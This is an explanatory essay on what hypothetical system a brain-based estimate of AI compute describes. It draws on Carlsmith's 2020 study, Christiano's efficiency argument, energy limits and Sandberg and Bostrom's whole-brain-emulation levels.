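# What hypothetical system should a brain-based estimate of AI compute describe?

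## What a brain-based compute estimate is an estimate of

A brain-based compute estimate uses facts about the human brain to estimate how much computing power a machine would need to do what people can do. The mathematician John von Neumann published an early figure in 1958, and many others have followed. Forecasters combine such figures with the falling price of computing to estimate when a machine with that much power will become affordable, and use that date to judge when artificial intelligence might reach human level. A recurring estimate is 1e15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros) floating-point operations per second, or FLOP/s. Carlsmith (2020) arrived at a figure of this size in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, a study for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving).

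Such results have no settled meaning when they are shortened to "the brain runs at 1e15 FLOP/s". A graphics chip contains circuits built to add and multiply numbers, so anyone with the specifications can count how many of these operations it performs each second. Brain cells instead pass ions and chemicals to one another, and somebody has to decide how that activity compares with arithmetic before anyone can count operations. Carlsmith began his project thinking that specialists might share a clear understanding of this comparison that he had not come across, but by the end he thought this much less likely.

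*Power and Presence*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998), rates the whole brain at about 100 million MIPS (millions of instructions per second, an older measure of computer speed). It also puts a person's ability to carry out general-purpose calculation at less than a millionth of a MIPS, or less than one instruction a second. The two ratings differ by a factor of at least 100 trillion, but both are sensible answers to the question of how fast the brain computes. The higher rating describes a computer that could imitate a person, while the lower describes a computer slow enough for a person to imitate. An estimate therefore needs a reference model, the hypothetical system whose compute the number describes.

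### Units, and the difference between running and training

A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is one addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers that a computer stores in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures an amount and FLOP/s measures a rate, like litres and litres per second. Carlsmith writes these large quantities as XeY, meaning X times ten to the power Y, so 4e8 is four hundred million. In 2020, a V100 graphics chip cost roughly $10,000 and could perform about 1e14 FLOP/s, while the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku cost about $1 billion and could perform about 4e17 FLOP/s.

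A computer must store information and move it to the right place in time, as well as do arithmetic. The neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich ran a large brain simulation that would have needed 10,000 terabytes of memory to store the strengths of all its connections. He didn't have that much, so his program regenerated the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step. Carlsmith assumes that memory and communication are ample enough to keep the arithmetic units busy, though not absurdly abundant. A machine whose rated FLOP/s matches one of his estimates might therefore still be inadequate, because it could have too little memory or move data too slowly.

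A second distinction, between running compute and training compute, matters more for forecasting. Running compute is the FLOP/s that a finished system needs to perform its tasks. Training compute is the total FLOP used to produce the system by machine learning, in which a program's internal settings change little by little as it works through examples. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, a program that sorts photographs into categories. It uses about 1e10 FLOP to classify one image and took about 1e19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much. At ten images a second, it would use 1e11 FLOP/s and take about three years to perform as many operations as its training did. Training takes so much compute because it consists largely of running the system repeatedly. For example, AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from the company DeepMind, played about five million games against itself while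 it learned.

Most compute figures quoted for the brain are for running compute. A forecaster who compares one of them with the available hardware learns when people could run a human-level system if they already had the software. What it would take to obtain the software is a separate question, which Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra addressed by using running figures like his as one input to estimates of training compute.

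### What the brain has, and what it does

Most accounts of how the brain processes information centre on neurons, cells that specialise in sending and receiving signals. When the voltage across a neuron's outer membrane reaches a threshold, the neuron fires, sending a brief electrical pulse, or spike, down a long fibre to the synapses, the junctions where it meets other cells. There the spike can trigger the release of chemicals that make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire. The size of this effect differs between synapses and changes with experience. *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (Carlsmith 2020), a shorter companion to the main study, gives rough figures of 1e11 neurons, 1e14 to 1e15 synapses, and an average firing rate between one spike every ten seconds and one spike a second. Together, these figures imply that spikes arrive at synapses 1e13 to 1e15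 times a second across the brain. The most common way to derive a compute estimate from the biology is to assign an amount of compute to each arrival.

A list of the brain's parts does not show which ones a computer would have to copy. Neuroscientists do not know what most neural circuits do, especially those far from the senses and the muscles, so they have trouble judging when a model of such a circuit is good enough. Carlsmith instead starts from the performance of the whole brain. He calls a computational model task-functional if it performs the tasks a typical human brain performs, by whatever means. He defines a task as a specified relation between inputs and outputs, which can include a deadline. One of his examples is to read a description of a complex software problem and, within an hour, write code that solves it. Another is to read a paper submitted to *Nature* and, within a week,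 write a review as good as the average reviewer's.

The definition deliberately excludes consciousness, moral status and personal identity, to the extent that they involve something other than turning inputs into outputs. If a task also needs a body, the model has to do only the brain's part. The estimate covers the compute needed for any given task a brain can perform, so the model doesn't have to match the best physicist and the best novelist at once. Normal adult brains differ in size by as much as a factor of two, but this hardly matters when the estimates are uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Carlsmith assumes, without arguing for it, that a sufficiently powerful ordinary computer could in principle perform all these tasks.

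### Enough, minimum and equivalent

Suppose a builder wants to put a brick bridge across a river and wonders whether there are enough bricks in the yard. Another bridge already crosses the river. If it is made of brick, the builder can count the bricks. If it is made of steel, the builder can try to work out how many bricks would replace a given amount of steel. Either way, if the investigation succeeds, the builder can reach a conclusion such as "100,000 bricks are enough".

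Carlsmith uses this analogy to separate three questions that people tend to confuse when they discuss the brain's computing power. The investigation just described shows how many bricks are enough. It does not give the minimum, because a cleverer design might need half as many, or a hundredth, and studying one example bridge does not provide a theory of the most efficient possible bridge. The number of bricks "equivalent" to a steel bridge is undefined until someone specifies in what respect the two should match, and the same is true of the FLOP/s equivalent to a brain.

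Carlsmith's study estimates how much compute is enough. This is the easiest of the three to support with evidence, because one working design proves that an amount suffices, while proving that a smaller amount would fail requires ruling out every other design. The minimum could still be only modestly lower. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Paul Christiano, Fall 2019-Spring 2020* that the brain's method for at least one of its many tasks is probably close to the most efficient possible and also uses much of the brain's capacity. If he is right, no program could perform the full range of tasks with vastly less compute than the brain's methods need. Carlsmith reports this argument but does not investigate it.

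The classic forecasts left unclear which question they addressed. Moravec defined his ratings by the smallest general-purpose computer that could mimic a creature's behaviour, which is a minimum. *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec 1998) likewise refers to the power "necessary" to match the brain's general intellectual performance. Yet his method could at best show how much power is enough. He took computer vision programs that detect edges and motion, roughly as the retina does, and used them to estimate the retina's work at 1,000 MIPS. He then multiplied by 100,000 because the brain is about that many times larger than the retina. This procedure doesn't rule out a better vision program that does the same job with fewer instructions.

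In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, which also includes remarks by Hanson (1998), Anders Sandberg estimated that 1e16 spikes a second pass between groups of cells in the cortex, the brain's outer layer. He allowed one computer instruction for each spike and got 1e10 MIPS, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Moravec answered that counting such events was not very useful, since "it is the final computation that matters, not the fuss in doing it". Sandberg's figure describes a machine that can process signals as fast as the brain passes them internally, while Moravec's describes one that produces the same results as the brain. More accurate counts of neurons and spikes would improve Sandberg's figure, but a forecaster would still have to decide which machine to care about.

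Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, gave both kinds of estimate in a 2005 book. According to Carlsmith, he estimated 1e14 to 1e15 calculations per second by scaling up from programs that reproduce the function of particular brain regions, and as much as 1e19 for a simulation detailed enough to capture an individual personality. Carlsmith finds some evidence that both forecasters were interested in task performance, however it is achieved, but he does not think this is clear.

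### Four families of concepts and five tests

Carlsmith sorts the possible meanings of "the brain's FLOP/s" into four families. The simplest is the compute required to perform the tasks, with no conditions on how a system performs them. Another adds a brain-likeness constraint, which requires the reference model to resemble the brain's internal workings to some stated degree. The estimate depends heavily on that degree. In a 2008 study of brain emulation, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave figures from 1e15 FLOP/s for a model of whole populations of neurons to 1e43 for one that follows the random behaviour of single molecules. A third family adds a findability constraint, which limits the reference model to systems that a stated process, such as human engineering or evolution, would or could produce. The fourth consists of other analogies between brains and computers.

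He then puts the same five questions to every concept:

- Does it pick out a single, well-defined number of FLOP/s?
- Does it avoid an arbitrary choice about what to focus on?
- If someone applies it to an ordinary computer, does it give the FLOP/s which that computer actually performs?
- Do the existing estimates in the literature bear on it?
- Does the number matter for when people will build AI that matches human performance?

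The first two questions are in tension. We can get a single number by stipulating how detailed the model must be, for instance that it must copy every neuron but can ignore the ion channels, the protein pores through which charge enters and leaves the cell. But we then have to justify that choice, and it is hard to say why the model should stop at neurons if one that also copied the ion channels would perform the tasks equally well.

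Christiano proposed the question about ordinary computers, which Carlsmith calls "One-FLOP-per-FLOP", to guard against overcounting. A V100 performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so a sound measure of computing capacity should yield 1e14 when applied to one. A measure that counts the FLOP needed to model every transistor will yield far more. By one estimate that Carlsmith cites, a digital circuit for multiplying two eight-bit numbers takes about 3,000 transistors. If modelling each transistor took even one FLOP, the measure would count 3,000 FLOP for a single multiplication. Engineers can spot this error in a chip because they know what the chip is for and at which level its arithmetic happens. No one has a comparable specification for the brain, so the same error is harder to spot there.

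The family of computer analogies shows how the tests work. The number of operations the brain performs per second depends on which step the analyst treats as basic. Ion channels open and close far more often than spikes arrive at synapses, and the philosopher Paul Thagard, who counted proteins instead of neurons, reached 1e21 calculations per second. The choice of what to count is arbitrary unless someone defends it. Even then, the count is useless for AI unless the analyst also says how many FLOP it takes to reproduce each operation and why a system built from those reproductions would perform the tasks. With those additions, the concept becomes a brain-likeness constraint.

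Asking how many FLOP/s the brain literally performs is not much better. A spike's effect on the receiving neuron's voltage may amount to an addition, which could be counted. But other processes in the cell may not correspond to any single arithmetic operation and may take many FLOP to capture, so the analyst again has to decide how faithful the copy should be.

Carlsmith sees more promise in a concept based on usefulness. It is the smallest number of FLOP/s that would cover everything a programmer of unlimited skill could use a machine to do. For a V100 this is 1e14, since no programmer can get more arithmetic out of the chip than it performs. For a brain, it is hard to say what counts as programming. If it means talking to people and giving them books, the brain's own ways of learning limit the result. If it means adjusting cells directly, the programmer will at some point have stopped using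 the brain and started building a new device from the same tissue. Carlsmith thinks someone could perhaps draw this line with reasonable precision, but he does not try. The concept would also set a harder standard than most people intend by "human-level", because it covers everything the hardware could do under ideal programming, including things no human has ever done. He accepts this as fitting for a measure of hardware.

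He thinks none of the concepts passes all five tests, and he regards none as obviously privileged, so his main estimate is broad and concerns only how much compute is enough. After consulting more than 30 experts, he thinks it more likely than not that a machine with 1e15 FLOP/s could match the brain's performance if it had the right software. He puts the chance that more than 1e21 FLOP/s is required at under 10%. These probabilities are his personal degrees of belief. His training is in philosophy, and neuroscientists have reached no consensus on the subject. He also warns that the way he found his experts may have favoured people sympathetic to lower figures.

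In the same study, 1e15 is also roughly his median for a narrower reference model, one with a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Both statements could be true even if the minimum were far below 1e15, since a design that ignores individual neurons might perform the tasks with less compute. Neither statement is a forecast of when a machine will perform them. In 2020, ten V100s costing about $100,000 in total could perform 1e15 FLOP/s, and Fugaku could perform 400 times as many, but nobody had software that would make either do everything a brain can do.

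## The most efficient program that could do the brain's tasks

The loosest definition of the reference model puts no condition on its method. The model is whichever program performs the brain's tasks with the fewest FLOP/s, however little it resembles a brain and whether or not anyone could ever find it. To turn this into a number, take one task and consider every program that could perform it, including programs that nobody will ever write. One of them needs the least running compute. Do the same for every task a typical brain can perform, and the largest result is the minimum for the brain as a whole. If c(P, T) is the FLOP/s that program P needs for task T, then:

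minimum = max over tasks T of [ min over programs P that perform T of c(P, T) ]

The estimate is the compute needed for the most demanding task, assuming each task is done by the most efficient program for it. Wasteful methods therefore don't affect the figure, but a single hard task can determine it, even if all the others need far less compute.

A working example gives only an upper limit on the compute this program would need. Existing brains and AI systems give at best indirect evidence about programs nobody has written. Carlsmith describes the minimum as the FLOP/s that "superintelligent aliens" would use if asked to match human performance with ordinary arithmetic. He thinks finding it would take a separate, difficult investigation, which he doesn't attempt.

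A faithful copy of a machine can need far more computing power than an efficient program that does the same tasks, even when people understand the machine completely. In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes gives the example of the Super Nintendo, a 1990 games console whose processor ran at about 3 megahertz. A programmer who tried to imitate the console perfectly in software struggled to reach full speed on a 3,000-megahertz PC. Yet in the 1990s people had played the same games on 25-megahertz PCs, using less exact imitations with patches for particular games. An estimate based only on the perfect imitation would have overstated the processor speed needed to play the games by a factor of more than 100.

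The fact that people put out little information doesn't show that the brain's tasks need little computation. The neuroscientist Markus Meister suggested to Carlsmith that various kinds of human movement convey only about 10 to 40 bits a second, but a problem with a short question and a short answer can take a lot of computation to solve. For example, the number RSA-240 is about 800 bits long, and finding its two prime factors took about 900 years of processor time on 2.1-gigahertz cores. That figure is only an upper limit on the computation needed, since a different method might take less.

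### Memory in place of arithmetic

A program could do a task with almost no FLOP by looking up the answer in a table that stores the correct response to every possible input. If memory were unlimited, the minimum FLOP for every task would therefore be close to zero, and the definition would be useless.

Such a table would need far more entries than there are atoms in the observable universe. A question of 125 characters, at eight bits each, is 1,000 bits long, and there are 2^1000, or about 1e301, strings of that length. The observable universe contains roughly 1e80 atoms. Carlsmith excludes the table by assuming that memory is not absurdly abundant. This adds a condition to a definition that was supposed to have none, and he concedes that trade-offs between FLOP/s and other resources may cause problems even in less extreme cases. Programmers often store intermediate results to avoid computing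 them again, or recompute them to save memory, as Izhikevich did in his brain simulation. The minimum FLOP/s therefore depends on how much memory is available.

The obvious limit on the program's memory is the brain's own memory, but estimates of that differ greatly. Carlsmith calculates that if each synapse stores about one byte, matching the brain's memory would take 3,000 to 30,000 V100 chips. Byrnes argues that what a brain has learned amounts to no more than about 100 billion bits once redundancy is removed, which would fit on one V100.

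The lowest plausible compute estimate also depends on how much memory the program has. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence could probably run human-equivalent intelligence at human speed on a 286, an Intel chip from 1982, perhaps with poorer fine motor control. Byrnes repeats an objection that processing live video takes at least a few operations for every pixel of every frame, which already exceeds what the chip can do. He adds that a 286 can address only 16 megabytes of memory. He suspects that this is too little to store the knowledge a person relies on, and that the chip is too slow to work out the missing knowledge whenever it needs it. The pixel objection is the right kind of evidence for a minimum because it applies to any program that must examine the whole picture, but it rules out very little, since modern chips are vastly faster than a 286.

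Moving data faster may also make up for less arithmetic. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano estimated that the brain moves about 1e11 bytes a second over short distances and 1e9 between distant regions. A V100 GPU can move about 1e12 bytes a second to and from its own memory, and 3e11 to and from other chips. He thought a machine with better communication than the brain might match its overall performance using less compute. The minimum FLOP/s needed to do the brain's tasks therefore depends on assumptions about communication as well as memory.

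### Christiano's argument that the gap is small

If the brain's methods were wasteful at everything, the minimum compute could be far below any brain-based estimate. Christiano thinks this is unlikely because the brain runs many algorithms and can be judged on countless tasks and kinds of input. He expects most algorithms to do reasonably well on some family of problems. Even if near-optimal methods are rare, there should be at least one task that uses a substantial share of the brain's resources and on which the brain comes within a factor of ten or a hundred of the best possible program. One such task is enough, because the most demanding task sets the minimum. He therefore expects that requiring the program to resemble the brain would make little difference to the estimate.

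He offers two comparisons from computer science. Computers in the 1960s were primitive, but many of their algorithms, including those for sorting, were probably close to optimal. Any method that sorts by comparing pairs of items needs at least 18.5 million comparisons in the worst case to sort a million items. Merge sort, which dates from the 1940s, needs about 19 million. Faster hardware has since made sorting much quicker, but no program that sorts this way could use many fewer comparisons.

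Christiano's other comparison is satisfiability, or SAT, the problem of deciding whether some assignment of "true" and "false" to a formula's variables makes the whole formula true. The simplest method tries every assignment. A formula with n variables has 2^n assignments, or about 1e15 for 50 variables. Much faster methods exist for many formulas, but Christiano reports a rough consensus among computer scientists that no method does much better than the simplest one on every formula. So an algorithm that looks very wasteful on ordinary cases can be close to the best possible when the task includes the hardest ones.

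The sorting example is weaker support than it appears, because programmers chose those methods for their efficiency at sorting, whereas no one chose the brain's methods for most of the tasks on a forecaster's list. The SAT example depends on requiring good results across the full range of inputs, as Christiano explicitly does for the brain. A program that failed only on the rarest and hardest cases would not meet his requirement, but it might still be very useful to an employer.

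The argument is also compatible with a somewhat lower minimum. Suppose running a copy of the brain's methods takes 1e15 FLOP/s, and the relevant task uses a tenth of the brain's capacity with a method that needs a hundred times as much compute as the best one. That task then implies only that the minimum is at least 1e12 FLOP/s.

### How much depends on the choice of tasks

The brain is certainly inefficient at some tasks. Carlsmith's example is multiplying two 32-bit numbers in one's head, which takes many spikes but would take a computer one FLOP. If a person needs five minutes, a machine that copied the brain at 1e15 FLOP/s would perform 3e17 FLOP to get the same answer. Christiano gave a chess example in a 2018 remark that Byrnes quotes, saying that a computation much smaller than an insect's brain can play far better than any human. Byrnes finds this plausible because he thinks a network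 with fewer than 50 million parameters can play at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses.

Christiano's argument requires only one task that the brain performs efficiently, so these cases don't contradict it. Carlsmith points out that the brain was not optimised for multiplying large numbers or playing board games, and he considers recognising objects such as predators and food a better test of what it can do. But a forecaster may not be interested in the task that sets the minimum. In the same 2018 remark, Christiano said that science makes better use of human brains than chess does, but that it was unclear how much better. He thought a mind only as smart as a crow, but designed for science and engineering, could conceivably outcompete people at them. If so, the minimum for scientific research could be far below the minimum for everything a brain does.

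Surgery gives some evidence about how much of the brain particular tasks need. Carlsmith cites a study of 71 patients whose severe seizures were treated by hemispherectomy, which removes or disconnects one half of the brain. In 34 of 53 of these patients, IQ changed by less than 15 points. Carlsmith expects that many tasks, perhaps including language and scientific reasoning, don't need the whole brain. He also expects that people could devise tasks that need most of it, and suggests that calligraphy and neurosurgery may depend heavily on the cerebellum, which is at the back of the brain and contains most of its neurons. Even so, leaving out whole regions is unlikely to reduce the estimate by a factor of ten.

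Byrnes likewise thinks that dropping irrelevant functions, such as the sense of smell, would save perhaps a factor of two. He thinks the differences between cells and chips could save more. In his view, the entire cerebellum is a workaround for how slowly neurons pass signals, a problem chips don't have. Larger savings would have to come from better methods for the remaining tasks, and brain injuries reveal little about such methods.

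### What the brain's energy use can show

Physics seems to offer a limit that doesn't depend on knowing the brain's methods. Erasing a bit of information turns two possible states of a machine into one, which reduces the disorder inside it. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total disorder to fall, so the machine must release some energy into its surroundings. Landauer's principle gives the least energy this can take: k × T × ln 2 for each bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant, which links temperature to energy, and T is the absolute temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, or 20 joules a second, at about 310 kelvin:

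energy per erased bit = 1.38e-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3e-21 joules

erased bits per second = 20 ÷ 3e-21 ≈ 7e21

This figure is generous, since perhaps 40% of the brain's energy goes to upkeep and other non-signalling work. To convert erased bits to FLOP/s, Carlsmith first supposes that the brain performs ordinary arithmetic. A standard operation on two eight-bit numbers produces one eight-bit number, so it erases at least eight bits. At that rate, 20 watts could power at most about 1e21 operations a second. Existing designs for digital multipliers also erase bits in their intermediate steps, about 500 in total for an eight-bit multiplication, which lowers the limit to 1e19.

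Landauer's principle limits how many bits the brain can erase, but it may not limit how many FLOP it takes to achieve the same results, which is what a forecaster wants to know. Some operations erase nothing. If a machine adds two numbers and keeps one of them along with the sum, it can always recover the other. In principle, a machine can carry out any computation in reversible steps like this, using modestly more time and memory. Finding the two prime factors of a number need not erase any information either, because the number and its factors determine each other, but it can still take an enormous amount of arithmetic.

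Christiano therefore denies that the energy needed for erasure alone sets an upper limit on the FLOP/s needed. In Open Philanthropy's notes, he imagines proteins that directly multiply large tables of numbers, the main operation in modern machine learning. Multiplications that erased nothing would have to be reversible, but they would be just as useful for learning. If evolution had found such proteins, brains might have relied on them from the start.

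He nonetheless thinks it extremely unlikely that brains compute reversibly, because reversible hardware is so hard to build. A reversible machine can't use energy to reset its parts to a known state, as a machine that erases bits can, so it has to work correctly whatever state each relevant part is in. The brain also seems to use far too much energy for reversible computing. Each spike in the cortex uses roughly ten to a hundred billion times the energy kT, which is close to the minimum needed to erase one bit. Michael Frank, who works on reversible computing, told Carlsmith that nearly reversible processes might possibly play some part in the brain, though he saw no sign of biology doing what engineers in his field try to do.

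Christiano prefers to count molecules of ATP, the brain's main energy supply. He would bet that the brain spends at least ten of them for as much useful computation as one FLOP provides. Carlsmith estimates that the brain uses at most about 2e20 ATP molecules a second, which would put the requirement below 2e19 FLOP/s. This estimate depends on a judgement about how efficient biological machinery is, and hardly at all on Landauer's principle. It also doesn't help find the minimum compute needed for the brain's tasks, because it only gives an upper bound on what the brain's own methods could require.

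### The hardest task a brain could be programmed to do

If someone found an unfamiliar computer running programs by a programmer of unknown skill, the least compute needed to do the same jobs could badly understate the machine's capacity, because the programs might be poor. Carlsmith's usefulness concept avoids this problem by assuming a programmer of unlimited skill, who would use the brain's cells for tasks that suit them better than long multiplication. On a V100, this programmer may use only the mechanisms that the chip's designers intended.

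No one designed the brain, so designers' intentions cannot settle what counts as programming it. If the programmer may adjust cells directly, Carlsmith would forbid using mechanisms that the brain does not already use to store or process information, as well as changes that turn the brain into a different device. Applying this rule requires knowing which mechanisms those are, and this is unclear for glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. Biologists long thought that glia mainly supported neurons, but now have evidence that some also process information. The rule would let the programmer adjust glia for computation only if they already store or process information.

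If "the tasks a brain can perform" includes everything it could be programmed to do, this concept is the same as the unconstrained minimum. Christiano's argument is more convincing for this broader set of tasks because it gives the brain more chances to be efficient at something. But many of the added tasks are ones no person has ever done, so a forecaster who wants to know when machines can do people's work has little reason to include them.

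### What a forecaster can rule out

No machine can perform a task until enough compute is available to run the most efficient program for it, so knowing the minimum compute required would give forecasters an earliest possible date. This requires a lower bound on the minimum, but the usual brain-based figures are upper bounds. Even if 1e15 FLOP/s is enough to do what a brain does, a forecaster can't conclude that a 1e14 FLOP/s chip is unable to do it, because a more efficient program might need less compute.

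Christiano's argument suggests a lower limit, but under the assumptions in the earlier example that limit is only 1e12 FLOP/s, a hundredth of what one V100 could perform in 2020. A shortage of FLOP/s alone would have ruled out human-level performance on the largest computers of that year only if the minimum exceeded Fugaku's 4e17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thought that enough compute was probably already available, but he notes that having enough leaves very uncertain when people will build the system.

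Others have gone further in treating software as the obstacle. In a discussion of *Brain efficiency much more than you wanted to know*, Jacob Cannell held that about 1,000 existing graphics chips could run 1,000 copies of a brain-sized network, and that only the lack of the right algorithms kept people from training one. Byrnes gave a 75% chance that a single high-end gaming PC from 2023 could run a system as capable as von Neumann at human speed, but only after someone had learned to build it and spent a few years making it efficient. Yudkowsky, whose guess at the minimum is the lowest of all, also guessed that the limit of human ingenuity might be human-level AI on a home computer from 1995. He did not know whether getting close to that limit would take a hundred years or a thousand.

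## A model that works the way the brain works

A forecaster can avoid guessing about programs nobody has written by requiring the reference model to work the way the brain does. The brain already performs the tasks, so a close enough copy of its workings should perform them too, and counts of neurons and synapses become direct evidence about the compute needed to run the model. However, it is hard to say how closely the model must copy the brain.

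Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, estimated what it would take to copy a human brain in software at different levels of detail. They use "simulation" for a program that reproduces a system's outward results, and "emulation" for one that also reproduces the internal causes of those results at some chosen level of description. Their scale has eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala presented at a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They give no processing figure for levels 1 and 2, which represent whole regions or functions of the brain, or for level 11, which follows quantum interactions. Their figures for the other levels are:

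| Level | What the model keeps track of | FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Average activity of groups of neurons | 1e15 |
| 4 | Individual neurons, their spikes and the state of their synapses | 1e18 |
| 5 | Voltages, currents and ion channels in small compartments of each cell | 1e22 |
| 6 | Also the concentrations of signalling chemicals and other small molecules | 1e25 |
| 7 | Also the concentrations of proteins and the activity of genes | 1e26 |
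| 8 | Also the states of protein complexes | 1e27 |
| 9 | Also where those complexes are inside the cell | 1e30 |
| 10 | The position of every molecule | 1e43 |

Each figure comes from multiplying the number of things the model tracks, the FLOP needed to update one of them, and the number of updates per second:

groups of neurons: 1e13 connections × 1 FLOP × 100 updates a second = 1e15 FLOP/s

single molecules: 1e25 molecules × 1,000 FLOP × 1e15 updates a second = 1e43 FLOP/s

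Molecules far outnumber the connections between groups of neurons, and they move so fast that the program must update them far more often.

The choice of level can move a forecast by a century. Under the more optimistic of two hardware trends that Sandberg and Bostrom considered, $1 million would buy enough processing power for the level 3 model in 2008 and for the level 10 model in 2111. Participants in an informal poll at the Oxford workshop tended to favour levels 4 to 6, which would require 1e18 to 1e25 FLOP/s. Two participants were more optimistic about simpler models, and two thought elements of levels 8 or 9 might be necessary, at least at first.

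Carlsmith suspects that there were strong selection effects in who attended. The participants also had a more demanding goal than most forecasters, because whole brain emulation aims to copy a particular brain. Fiala thought that capturing what is specific to an individual required at least level 4. A model that has to write software, but doesn't have to reproduce a particular person's memories, might need less detail.

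### Why one level and not another

Sandberg and Bostrom give a physical reason to stop at a particular level of detail, and they call it scale separation. In some systems, the large, slow processes are insensitive to the details of the small, fast ones. Physicists can predict how the light in a laser grows and decays without following each atom. A program that imitates an old computer can copy the computer's bits and ignore its electric currents. A turbulent fluid has no such separation, so nobody can predict its large-scale motion without simulating the small-scale motion too.

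Whole brain emulation depends on the brain having at least one such break between scales. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest that this break might come at the synapse, where a simple rule for how the synapse affects signals could replace the detailed chemistry. It might also come between individual molecules and their overall concentrations. They conclude that emulating the brain is infeasible if it has no such break.

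But a system can have several breaks, and each would justify a different number. Carlsmith asks, for example, how many FLOP/s it would take to play the video game *Donkey Kong* "the way the MOS 6502 does it". The MOS 6502 is a simple processor from the 1970s. A copy could reproduce every transistor, only the logic gates made from transistors, or only the chip's instructions, which different circuits would carry out.

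The 6502 chip has a few thousand transistors and a clock that ticks about a million times a second. A copy that uses one FLOP per transistor per tick needs a few billion FLOP/s. A copy that reproduces only the chip's instructions plays the same game but performs at most 500,000 instructions per second, because the chip takes at least two ticks to carry out each one. Engineers know everything relevant about the 6502, so the difference between these counts doesn't come from a lack of data.

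Researchers studying brains also have to discover what the levels of description are. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied versions of standard neuroscience methods to a simulated 6502 chip. They could observe and alter any part of it, which neuroscientists cannot do with a brain. The methods revealed interesting patterns but did not meaningfully explain how the chip organises its processing. Better recordings of neurons may therefore fail to reveal the right level of description, even if there is one.

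### Attempts to fix the level

Under the loosest standard, the model only has to be "reasonably brain-like." Carlsmith asks in response whether birds are reasonably plane-like, and whether the units of an artificial neural network are reasonably neuron-like. These units add up weighted inputs and apply a simple function to the total. One person could accept them as sufficiently neuron-like while another insisted that the model include ion channels, and their compute estimates would differ by many orders of magnitude.

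A precise list of required features removes the vagueness. It might include neuron-like units, the brain's wiring, all-or-nothing spikes and realistic average firing rates, and leave out ion channels, proteins and fluctuations in voltage. This gives a single number, but the choice of features is arbitrary, like requiring a copy of the 6502 to have the same adder but not necessarily the same gates.

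The vision researcher David Marr drew a distinction that seems to offer a better answer. He separated the task a system performs, the algorithm it uses and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. In *Donkey Kong*, the task is to turn the player's moves into the right pictures and score. The algorithm includes how the system represents the player's position and the steps for updating it, and the physical parts are the transistors. A forecaster could then ask how many FLOP/s are needed to run the brain's algorithm on any suitable hardware.

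But the 6502 runs algorithms at several levels at once. The game's program is one algorithm, each of its instructions sets off a procedure inside the chip, and the circuit that adds two numbers follows its own procedure. A copy that replaces this circuit with a faster one keeps the program's algorithm but changes the one for addition. We can count the operations in a written algorithm, but with a physical object we first have to decide which of its many procedures to write down. Brains may also separate algorithm from physical parts less cleanly than computers do.

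A model that reproduces the lowest algorithmic level should reproduce everything above it. Choosing that level still leaves open what the model must include, since Carlsmith does not know how to tell whether ion channels lie above or below it. Neuroscientists who build models seldom need to answer this question, because they are happy to leave out anything that doesn't affect the behaviour they are studying.

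The lowest level also gives the wrong answer for machines whose capacity we know. A V100 graphics chip has about 2e10 transistors and a clock that ticks about 1e9 times a second. Allowing one FLOP per transistor per tick gives:

2e10 transistors × 1e9 ticks a second × 1 FLOP = 2e19 FLOP/s

The chip performs 1e14 FLOP/s, so this standard overstates its capacity by a factor of 200,000. Programmers who simulated a 6502 processor transistor by transistor had the same problem. Their simulated chip ran at about 1 kilohertz, a thousandth of the original's speed, on a roughly 1-gigahertz computer.

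A count of spikes and synapses may overstate what the brain's tasks require in the same way. Carlsmith doesn't think the comparison with the V100 shows by how much, because no one knows which parts of a brain correspond to transistors. Someone who didn't understand the V100 couldn't correct 2e19 to 1e14 by studying its transistors alone. The count could also be too low if the model leaves out something the tasks depend on.

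The highest-level description of the brain might include only how it divides its work between two hemispheres. In Open Philanthropy's notes, Christiano points out that a model could reproduce this division and then do the work inside each hemisphere as efficiently as possible. The definition would then be almost the same as the unconstrained minimum, and just as hard to estimate. This definition can also understate a computer's capacity. If a V100 is running an inefficient program, a model that has to match only the program's broad outline could use fewer FLOP/s than the chip performs.

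Nick Beckstead, who guided Carlsmith's project, suggested a rule to exclude the hemisphere trick. Under this rule, every state of the model's algorithm must correspond to a state of the brain, and every transition between the model's states must correspond to a transition between the matching brain states. A maximally efficient program would presumably break the rule by passing through states with no counterpart in the brain.

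To apply Beckstead's rule, we have to say how exact the correspondence must be and which operations count as single steps. Suppose a copy of the 6502 stores the same sequence of numbers as the original. If adding two numbers counts as one step, the copy may add them by any method; otherwise, it needs a counterpart for every carried digit. We therefore still have to choose a level of detail when we choose the basic steps. Carlsmith also suspects that the rule requires such an exact copy that it would overcount an ordinary computer's FLOP/s, though he thinks something like it might eventually work.

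Two of the experts he consulted, Rosa Cao and Chris Eliasmith, think that no single model of the brain is privileged. Eliasmith thinks the right account of how the brain works depends on what the questioner wants to know. A forecaster wants to know what it takes to perform the tasks, so every level of detail that is enough to perform them is equally good.

### A unit for every neuron and synapse

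Carlsmith nevertheless gives probabilities for one brain-like model, because it fits the evidence he knows best. The model must perform the brain's tasks and meet two further conditions:

- It has a unit for every neuron and a connection for every synapse. Units may have internal structure, and the model may include other things.
- These units and connections play roughly the same part in performing the tasks as the neurons and synapses do in the brain.

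The second condition rules out a model that contains a network of 1e11 units but performs its tasks with a separate, highly efficient program.

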